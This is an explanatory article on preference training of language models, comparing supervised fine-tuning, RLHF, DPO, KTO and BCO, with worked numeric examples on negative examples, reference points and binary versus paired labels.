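# Binary labels and negative examples in preference training of language models

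## How language models are trained on judged answers

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements of answers rather than more examples to copy. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any passage. They then fine-tune it on example answers so that it replies to a question, where the pretrained model might have continued with more questions. For preference training, people or other models then judge answers, either by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt or by marking a single answer as good or bad.

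Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three main kinds of training after pretraining: preference training, imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training drew most of the attention in early 2023, but checkable tasks have taken a growing share of the computing since late 2024.

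### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever the answer contains so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If x is the prompt and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

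An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Real answers are hundreds of tokens long, and the product shrinks quickly with length. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same hundred-token answer has a log-probability of about −69, which a computer can store and compare without trouble. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and more likely answers have log-probabilities closer to zero. A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so an answer whose log-probability rises by 0.69 becomes twice as likely.

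### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and change the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those answers. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log p(y | x) for a prompt x and answer y, averaged over the examples. It usually excludes the prompt's tokens, since the model is meant to learn to answer users, not to predict what they will ask. The dataset need not be enormous. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

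SFT trains the model to reproduce every example in such a dataset, so a developer who knows that an answer is bad can only leave it out. Raising the probability of the right token lowers the probability of others, because the probabilities at each step must add up to one, but nothing in the data determines which others fall. A bad answer often shares its topic, format and much of its wording with a good one, so training on the good answer may not make the bad one less likely.

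Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. The log-probability of the rejected answers, which the model never trained on, rose along with that of the preferred answers and was at times even higher. This was a pilot study on one small model, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. But the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss has no term that penalises rejected answers, whatever the model's size.

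Lambert similarly describes SFT as adjusting the model token by token towards a specific text, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid. Whether preference training does teach the model what to avoid is much less settled than this description suggests.

### Two ways to record a judgement

A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. A *binary label* marks a single answer as desirable or undesirable, without comparing it to another answer. Here is an invented example in both formats.

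| Format | Prompt | Answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Chosen |
| | (the same prompt) | About three minutes. | Rejected |
| Binary labels | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water. | Desirable |
| | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney. | Undesirable |

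The pair records a relative judgement, so it would look the same whether both answers were poor or both were excellent. The label on "Sydney" is absolute, but the entry contains no better answer for comparison. In either format, the rejected or undesirable answer is a *negative example*, an answer whose probability training is meant to lower.

Ouyang and colleagues collected many comparisons at once by having labellers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives thirty-six. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have reversed a fair number of the pairs. Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about single answers, such as whether an answer made things up or gave harmful advice. The researchers trained on the rankings and used the yes-or-no labels to evaluate their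 models.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Reinforcement learning has supplied some of the vocabulary. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood after SFT, and it serves as the fixed point from which researchers measure change. The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

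KL(policy ‖ reference) = sum over answers y of policy(y) × log [ policy(y) / reference(y) ]

Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the log-ratios are log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The divergence is their average weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. The measure is not symmetrical, since swapping the two models gives 0.51.

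The weighting matters for negative examples in particular. Let training push B further down, from a probability of 0.01 to 0.0001. B's log-ratio plunges from −3.9 to −8.5, yet the divergence only creeps from 0.64 to 0.69, because the policy hardly ever produces B any more. A limit on the KL divergence thus does little to hold back the suppression of an answer that has already become rare. (With real models nobody can sum over all possible answers, and researchers estimate the divergence from samples.)

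### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older and more elaborate way to train on comparisons. After SFT, developers build a reward model, typically a copy of the language model altered to return a single score r for a prompt and an answer. They fit the scores to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests in which the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when answer 1 leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Because only differences count, adding a constant to all the scores leaves the predictions unchanged, and the scale has no natural boundary between good and bad. The policy then generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning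 algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise the average score minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. A larger beta holds the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, and their labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

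RLHF takes a lot of computation because it involves several models and constant sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs only binary labels. Both methods replace a learned score with the log-ratio between the policy and a reference model.

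### Whose answers the model trains on

In RLHF the policy learns from answers it has just generated, which researchers call *on-policy* data. *Off-policy* data come from another source, such as a different model, a human writer or a downloaded dataset. If developers sample answers from the model after SFT and collect judgements on them, the data are on-policy at the first training step and become less so with every update.

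Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO using pairs of answers sampled from the reference model, but acknowledge that people would rather reuse public datasets than collect new judgements. If another model produced the answers in such a dataset, they recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference, to narrow the mismatch between the reference model and the one that produced the answers.

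The source of the answers matters for negative examples. Lowering the probability of an answer that the model was already very unlikely to give removes little from what users would see, while lowering the probability of a frequent mistake can remove much more. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems and on full-scale language models. In general, methods did better if they sampled answers from the policy (the model being trained) or if they had a *negative gradient*, meaning a part of the update that lowers the probability of certain answers. Methods that only raised the probability of good answers in a fixed dataset did worse. This is evidence that lowering the probability of some answers helps performance, though overall scores can also improve for reasons other than the model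 learning what to avoid.

### Earlier attempts to train on bad text

The idea of training against unwanted text is older than DPO and KTO. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to cure language models of repeating themselves. Their method, unlikelihood training, keeps the ordinary loss for the correct next token and adds a penalty for each unwanted token c:

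−log(1 − p(c))

When the token's probability is 0.99, the penalty is 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is almost zero, so training pushes the probability down less strongly as the token becomes less likely. The cruder alternative is to minimise log p of the bad answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that log p has no lower limit, so an optimiser can keep reducing it for ever.

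Welleck and colleagues needed no human judges to find negative examples, because a simple rule can detect repetition. One version of their method penalised tokens that had already occurred earlier in the text. Another let the model write continuations and penalised the tokens in any repeated phrase, which makes the negative examples on-policy. When both versions were combined and the model always picked its most likely next token, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 6%, compared with under 1% in human text. Training on the model's own continuations took only 1,500 updates, and the model could still predict ordinary text almost as well as before. People who compared continuations chose the retrained model's over the original's 82% of the time. The result is clear, but repetition is a narrow fault that can be located in particular tokens, which is usually not possible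 with a misleading or callous answer.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) handled bad text quite differently, by labeling it and training on it. In their version of conditional training, an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of the training data, and a special control token meaning "good" or "bad" is placed in front of it. The model then trains on all the text in the ordinary way. To generate text, the user starts the model with the "good" token. Training doesn't penalize the bad text, so the model learns to distinguish the two kinds and can still produce the bad kind when given the "bad" token.

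They pretrained models of 124 million parameters, which was small even then, and scored the toxicity of the models' output with a classifier that estimates the probability that text is offensive. The average score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. In the same tests, unlikelihood training substantially reduced toxicity, but it barely helped to keep personal information out of the text or to make Python code follow the standard style guide. Conditional training performed better across the tasks, although it did not make the models safe against a determined adversary. When another language model searched for prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour, the scores kept getting worse over ten rounds without levelling off.

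### Three open questions

A developer first needs to know what data to collect. A comparison requires a judge to weigh two answers to the same prompt, whereas a good-or-bad label can come from one reaction to one answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels are cheaper and more plentiful, but this does not settle how much is lost without the comparison.

Negative examples may not teach a model avoidance. Training can make one bad answer less likely without making the model less prone to similar ones, and the probability taken from that answer moves to others, which may also be bad. Wang and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about what lowering an answer's probability does: some describe it as forgetting, some as a restraint on the rest of training, and others as an indirect way of steering the model towards better answers.

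A behaviour that appears in tests right after preference training may not last, because developers often train the model further and users will give it prompts that no one anticipated.

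## The DPO and KTO objectives and the data they need

DPO and KTO both work with the change that training has made to an answer's log-probability. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

d(y) = log [ policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]

d(y) is zero if the policy and the reference model give the answer the same probability, positive if training has made the answer more likely, and negative if training has made it less likely. Multiplying d(y) by beta (β) gives the answer's *implicit reward*. DPO compares the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt. KTO has only one answer at a time, so it compares that answer's implicit reward with an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall.

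### The best policy for a given reward

The RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution on paper, and Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on it. For a single prompt, the goal is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × d(y)

over answers sampled from the policy. (The average of d(y) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence.) Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm leaves the average of

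log { policy(y | x) / [ reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ] }

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets, if the bracket's values added up to one over all possible answers. In general they don't. Let Z(x) be what they do add up to. Dividing the bracket by Z(x) makes it a proper probability distribution, at the price of an extra term, −log Z(x), which is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the rescaled bracket:

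best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, we multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. Here is an invented example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
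| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

C has a higher reward than B, but it started out so unlikely that with β at 1 the best policy still gives B the higher probability. Halving β is enough for C's higher reward to outweigh its low starting probability.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

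### How the prompt's term cancels

The way round this is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β × log [ best policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ] + β × log Z(x)

The first part is the implicit reward of the answer under the best policy. The second part depends on the prompt but not on the answer. In the example with β = 1, log Z(x) is 0.77, and the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, so the gaps between them are the same as the gaps between the true rewards.

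Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps, the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel when it compares two answers to one prompt. What is left is a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one answer, and it contains nothing except the policy and the reference model. Putting the model in training in the place of the best policy, and fitting it to the recorded comparisons, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

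DPO loss = −log σ( β × d(chosen) − β × d(rejected) )

This formula has no separate term for the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

The cancellation works only if both answers belong to the same prompt. If a developer compared answers to two different prompts, the difference in reward would still contain β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂), and nobody can compute either term. With a single answer, there is no second term to cancel β log Z(x). The problem is more than computational, because a good-or-bad label is a judgement about the level of the reward, which the implicit reward does not determine. Adding 10 to all three rewards in the example would make Z(x) about 22,000 times larger but leave the best policy unchanged. A's implicit reward would still be −0.77, so it cannot be used to tell whether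 A is a terrible answer or the least good of three excellent ones.

(The same cancellation works for a ranking of more than two answers, and Rafailov and colleagues give a version of the loss for that case.)

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that replacing an explicit reward with an implicit one loses no generality. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same comparisons and lead to the same best policy. In each family of equivalent functions, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

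The guarantee applies to an ideal case in which the policy can be any probability distribution and judges choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. In practice, a network uses the same parameters for all its answers, and a dataset compares only a few of them. The loss then controls the gap between the two answers in each pair but does not determine where the rest of the probability goes.

### What a DPO update does

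A gradient of log policy(y | x), written ∇ log policy(y | x), is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the answer's log-probability rises fastest. For one pair, a step that reduces the DPO loss goes in the direction

β × σ( β × d(rejected) − β × d(chosen) ) × [ ∇ log policy(chosen | x) − ∇ log policy(rejected | x) ]

The terms in the square brackets raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The second term is the negative gradient. The factor in front, σ(…), is the pair's weight. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 in implicit reward and rises to 0.88 when it trails by 2. Pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues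 report that a version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

A drawback is that a pair whose labels were accidentally swapped also looks like a pair the policy has ranked wrongly. As the policy gets better at ranking such answers correctly, the mislabelled pair has a stronger effect on training, in the wrong direction.

DPO gives both answers in a pair the same weight, and its loss falls whenever the gap between their log-probabilities widens, whichever answer's probability changes. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation notes that in practice the gap typically widens because rejected answers become less likely, rather than because chosen ones become more likely.

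### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

KTO starts from a theory of how people value gains and losses. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, not by its absolute size. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this value function for an outcome z and a reference point z₀:

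value = (z − z₀)^α if z is at or above z₀

value = −λ × (z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

The median person in their experiments had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25. With those numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129, which illustrates loss aversion. A gain of $200 has a value of about 106, less than twice that of a $100 gain, which illustrates diminishing sensitivity. The full theory also covers how people overestimate the chance of rare events, but Ethayarajh and colleagues leave that part out because people never see a language model's full distribution of answers.

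Ethayarajh and colleagues use the value function to define a family of training losses that they call *human-aware losses*. A loss belongs to the family if, up to a constant, it is an average over the training data of

a × v( implied reward − reference point )

Here the implied reward is d(y) times a scaling factor, v is any non-decreasing function, a is a nonzero coefficient, and the reference point is the average implied reward over some specified set of answers. DPO qualifies as a human-aware loss, with scaling factor β, log σ as v, a coefficient of −1, and the implied reward of the rejected answer as the reference point. The clipped objective of PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, also qualifies. Conditional training with "good" and "bad" control tokens does not. When the policy and the reference model are identical, a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model they are,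 but conditional training uses the ordinary next-token loss, which varies from model to model.

The name promises more than the definition asks for. Nothing in it requires v to be steeper for losses than for gains, so a loss can be human-aware with no loss aversion in it. (Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that they chose the term by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods and don't claim that a simple formula understands people.)

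### The KTO loss

Within this family, KTO makes two changes to DPO. It replaces the single rejected answer with a reference point based on everything the policy might answer, and it uses a value function with a shape closer to Kahneman and Tversky's. Their original formula was numerically unstable in training because of the exponent α, so Ethayarajh and colleagues substituted the logistic function σ. It has the same bend, flattening out as one moves away from the reference point in either direction. For a single labelled answer, the loss is

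desirable answer: λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β × (d(y) − z₀) ) ]

undesirable answer: λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β × (z₀ − d(y)) ) ]

where λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two labels, both 1 by default. The loss for a desirable answer falls as its d(y) rises above z₀, and the loss for an undesirable answer falls as its d(y) drops below z₀. Neither can ever leave the range from zero to its weight. A DPO pair has no such ceiling, and its loss keeps growing the more badly the policy misranks the two answers. β determines how quickly the curve flattens, which in practice has much the same effect as in DPO of controlling how far the policy moves.

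Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on a posited value function rather than deriving it by solving the RLHF objective for single answers. In the loss, the label specifies which side of the reference point the answer should be on. This doesn't solve the problem of the unknown term β log Z(x), but KTO doesn't need pairs because it doesn't involve recovering the reward from the label.

The weights also differ from λ in prospect theory, which applies to whatever falls below the reference point. In KTO each weight is tied to a label, so λ_D applies to a desirable answer even while its probability is below the reference point. The two schemes would match only once training had completely succeeded, with every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a finer scheme to later work.

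### Estimating the reference point

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Measuring it properly would require sampling answers from the policy throughout training, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from mismatched prompts and answers. They shift the answers in the current small batch by one, so that each prompt gets the next prompt's answer and the last prompt gets the first answer. For example, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" might be paired with "Sydney." The estimate of z₀ is the average d(y) over these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative. If a batch of four gives values of 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, z₀ is 0.2 for all four examples.

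The estimate uses mismatched answers because people often picked the matching ones for being good or bad, so their d(y) values are unusually large and would poorly represent the policy's general drift. This shortcut is still biased. It measures how the policy treats answers unrelated to the prompt, while the KL divergence concerns answers the policy would actually give, and setting negative averages to zero pushes the estimate up. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend it by arguing that a human judge's reference point would also be biased, since people give too much weight to whatever they have just seen. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

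z₀ is meant to keep crude changes to the policy from lowering the loss much. Suppose the policy raises the probability of desirable answers by making all short answers likelier, whatever the prompt. The mismatched prompt-answer pairs also become likelier, which raises z₀, so the desirable answers gain little relative to it. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn what specifically makes an answer desirable. This seems a little strong, because they treat z₀ as a constant when they compute each update, so it can change the size of an example's contribution but not its direction.

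### Why the reference point falls to about zero after SFT

Developers often run SFT on a set of good answers, keep the resulting model as the reference, and then reuse those answers as the desirable examples for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that in this case the estimate of z₀ quickly approaches zero. The policy has already learned the desirable answers and can improve little on them. The remaining training takes probability away from the undesirable answers, and that probability tends to scatter over many other answers, changing each only slightly.

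This creates little divergence. Suppose the undesirable answers to a prompt have a combined probability of 2% under the reference model, and training removes them entirely. If training spreads that 2% over the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, each becomes 1/0.98 times as likely, and the KL divergence is log(1/0.98), or about 0.02. Multiplied by a β of 0.1, this divergence shifts the position on the logistic curve by 0.002, which makes no practical difference.

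The shortcut can also push the estimate down in this situation. The policy may learn to give undesirable answers less probability after any prompt, which makes d(y) negative for the mismatched combinations that contain them. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore say that developers can set z₀ to zero here and save the extra computation. They advise against this when there was no SFT beforehand or when the SFT examples came from outside the KTO data.

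In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapt KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in parallel rather than writing it from left to right. They can't compute exact log-probabilities for these models, so they estimate a lower bound instead. For the reference point, they replace the shortcut with the plain average of d(y) over the batch, with prompts and answers correctly matched. This needs no extra computation and keeps examples near the steep middle part of the logistic curve, where they still affect training. But the estimate then includes the hand-picked good and bad answers that Ethayarajh and colleagues were trying to keep out of it.

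### How hard each example pushes

For a single answer, a step that reduces the KTO loss goes in the direction

± λ × β × σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)) × ∇ log policy(y | x), where s = β × (d(y) − z₀)

with a plus sign for desirable answers, a minus sign for undesirable ones, and λ standing for λ_D or λ_U. The product σ(s) × (1 − σ(s)) plays the part that σ(…) plays in DPO. It is largest when the answer is exactly at the reference point and fades on both sides. The table compares the two weights, leaving out β and λ. For DPO, the position is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one in implicit reward. For KTO, it is s.

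| Position | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

On the right-hand side of the curve, where a desirable or chosen answer already scores well, both methods make only small updates. They differ on the left. At −4, DPO updates on a pair at almost full strength, while KTO barely updates on a desirable answer. The curve is mirrored for undesirable answers, and KTO barely updates on those far below the reference point or far above it, even though the ones far above are those a developer might most want to suppress.

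Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this because human feedback is noisy. If an answer keeps losing probability despite being labelled desirable, the label may well be wrong, and KTO then learns almost nothing from it. They acknowledge that KTO may also learn almost nothing from examples that are hard but correct, and so fail to learn a complicated pattern of preferences. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data as remedies. With a β of 0.1, an answer reaches position −4 only when d(y) is 40 below the reference point. That is a huge change in probability for a short answer, but less remarkable for one of several hundred tokens, since d(y) is summed over all of them.

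### A worked example

A prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer can be split into a desirable and an undesirable example for KTO. In this illustration, β is 0.1, both KTO weights are 1, and z₀ is zero. The policy equals the reference model before training, and training then lowers the log-probability of both answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −20 | −21 |
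| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −22 | −26 |
| d(chosen) | 0 | −1 |
| d(rejected) | 0 | −4 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.554 |
| KTO loss, chosen answer | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| KTO loss, rejected answer | 0.500 | 0.401 |
| KTO loss, total | 1.000 | 0.926 |

The chosen answer is now 37% as likely as it was, and the rejected answer about 2% as likely. Their implicit rewards are −0.1 and −0.4, so the chosen answer leads by 0.3. The DPO loss is therefore −log σ(0.3) = 0.554, down from 0.693 when both rewards were zero, even though the chosen answer has become less likely.

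KTO has a separate loss term for the chosen answer, but this does not guarantee that the chosen answer won't become less likely. In this example, the chosen answer's term worsens from 0.5 to 0.525, while the rejected answer's term improves by four times as much, so the total loss falls. A developer who watches only the total would not notice that the chosen answer had become less likely, although the separate terms would show it.

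If both answers lose 3 from their log-probabilities, the DPO loss stays at 0.693 because the gap between them is unchanged. The KTO terms become 0.574 and 0.426, which still add up to 1, so the total KTO loss changes here only if the terms have unequal weights. With λ_D at 4/3, it rises slightly, from 1.167 to 1.191.

The KTO loss also depends on the choice of reference point. If the batch contained only these two answers and the reference point were the batch average, which Jindal and colleagues use, the reference point would be −2.5 after the changes in the table. The chosen answer would then be 1.5 above it, and its term would improve to 0.463 even though its probability had dropped. With such a reference point, KTO becomes a relative method, like DPO.

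### Weighting desirable and undesirable examples

Binary labels rarely come in equal numbers. To compensate, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

lies between 1 and 3/2. If there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U can stay at 1 while λ_D goes up to somewhere between 10 and 15.

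They found this range by trial and error, and the best value depended on the data. On subsets of three public datasets of human judgements, a ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever label was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic feedback, 1:1 was better. *KTO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for its KTO software, gives a narrower range of 1:1 to 4:3.

All of these settings give desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. That is odd because KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose median subject weighed losses more than twice as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. When Jindal and colleagues removed some of the examples with each label in turn, they also found that their model benefited more from the desirable ones.

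The rule has an exception when the priority is avoiding the worst outcomes, as in toxicity prevention. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that it may then be better to give undesirable examples more total weight than desirable ones, but they do not specify a ratio. A developer who copies the standard settings into a safety project is therefore using numbers that were tuned mostly for other purposes.

### What a dataset must contain

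Hugging Face's software automatically converts preference pairs into binary labels for KTO by marking every chosen answer as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in their experiments but call the assumption behind this naive. The better of two bad answers is labeled desirable, and the worse of two good ones undesirable. Converting binary labels into preference pairs is possible only for prompts that have at least one answer with each label. If the feedback consists of scores, the simplest approach for KTO is to use a threshold to separate desirable from undesirable answers and give extreme scores more weight.

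KTO needs more than one example per batch because it estimates z₀ from mismatched prompts and answers, which it makes by shifting the answers along within the batch. With only one example, the prompt would get its own answer back. Accumulating gradients over many tiny batches doesn't help, because Hugging Face's software estimates z₀ separately in each one. Hugging Face warns that the estimate will be poor if these batches are too small, even when the combined batch is large. Its software also reads the examples in a fixed order, so each prompt always gets the same mismatched answer.

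The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times the rate for DPO, and they advise starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. They also report that too high a rate makes the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable answers fall together. Hugging Face recommends a lower rate, of no more than 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most models at a β of 0.1.

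| Requirement | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected | None; each answer has its own label |
| Label balance | Always equal, since each pair has one of each | Can be uneven; adjust the weights to a ratio between 1:1 and 3:2, or favour undesirable examples where preventing harm comes first |
| Reference model | Yes; usually the model as it was before DPO | Yes; usually the model as it was before KTO |
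| Prior SFT | Expected; if no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train one on the chosen answers | Optional for a sufficiently good pretrained model, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues |
| Minimum batch size | One pair | Two examples at a time to estimate z₀; Hugging Face advises at least four |

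## When binary labels can replace comparisons

A developer who has collected only thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks cannot compute the DPO loss, which requires two answers to the same prompt. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) found an upper bound on the DPO loss that a developer can estimate from labels on single answers. Reducing this bound lowers the maximum possible DPO loss without comparing answers. Their method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), treats the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an answer is desirable. The classifier's score is the answer's implicit reward, and σ(score) is the predicted probability that the answer is desirable.

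### An upper bound on the DPO loss

Classifiers of this kind usually learn by binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. If a is the implicit reward of the chosen answer in a pair and b is that of the rejected answer, the cross-entropy for the two answers together is

−log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

while the DPO loss is −log σ(a − b). Since −log σ(z) equals log(1 + exp(−z)), the cross-entropy is the logarithm of

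[1 + exp(−a)] × [1 + exp(b)] = 1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−a) + exp(b)

The DPO loss is the logarithm of 1 + exp(b − a), and the cross-entropy is the logarithm of 1 + exp(b − a) + exp(−a) + exp(b). The last two terms are positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger.

If training works as intended, a rises and b falls, which shrinks both extra terms and tightens the bound. But the bound can also be loose. Before training, a and b are zero, the DPO loss is 0.693 and the cross-entropy is 1.386. Suppose training then raises a to 2 and b to 1. The DPO loss drops to 0.313, because the chosen answer now scores 1 higher than the rejected one. The cross-entropy rises to 1.440, because the classifier now gives the rejected answer a 73% chance of being desirable.

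Jung and colleagues correct for this with a *reward shift*, which subtracts the same number δ from both implicit rewards. The gap between a and b stays the same, so the cross-entropy is still an upper bound whatever δ is. The extra terms become exp(−(a − δ)) and exp(b − δ). Their product is exp(b − a) for every δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when δ is halfway between a and b. In the example, setting δ to 1.5 would lower the cross-entropy from 1.440 to 0.948.

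Unpaired labels don't provide an a and b for each prompt, so BCO uses a single δ for the whole dataset, the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable answers, which the software tracks as a moving average. This is close to what Jindal and colleagues did when they used the batch average as KTO's reference point, and it likewise means that the loss on good answers can fall even as they become less likely. In the earlier worked example, training made the chosen answer less likely, leaving it with an implicit reward of −0.1 and the rejected answer with −0.4. Without a shift, the chosen answer's term in the cross-entropy rises from 0.693 to 0.744. With δ at −0.25, it instead falls to 0.621. The shift brings BCO closer to DPO, whose loss can also fall when good answers lose probability.

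Jung and colleagues offer the bound as a theoretical foundation for training on binary signals, but it does not hold for KTO. KTO's loss has an upper limit, so it cannot always exceed DPO's loss, which has none. If a is −10 and b is 10, the DPO loss is 20 and the two KTO terms add up to just under 2. However, when both KTO terms are close to zero, the DPO loss must also be small.

### Why the prompts have to match

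The bound applies to pairs of answers, but a dataset of single labels contains no pairs. Jung and colleagues can still apply the bound because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The average cross-entropy over many pairs is therefore the sum of an average over chosen answers and an average over rejected ones. A developer can estimate these from separate examples, so no prompt has to appear twice. But both averages must be over the same mix of prompts, because otherwise their sum is no longer the cross-entropy of any set of pairs.

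Real feedback easily breaks this condition. Jung and colleagues give the example of a deployed model that is good at writing and poor at coding, so its thumbs-up marks come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down marks mostly from coding prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 thumbs-up marks are for writing and 20 for coding, with the proportions reversed among 100 thumbs-down marks. A classifier can then do fairly well by recognising the topic. The ideal classifier for this dataset would subtract 1.39, which is log(0.8/0.2), from the score of every coding answer, good or bad, and add 1.39 to the score of every writing answer.

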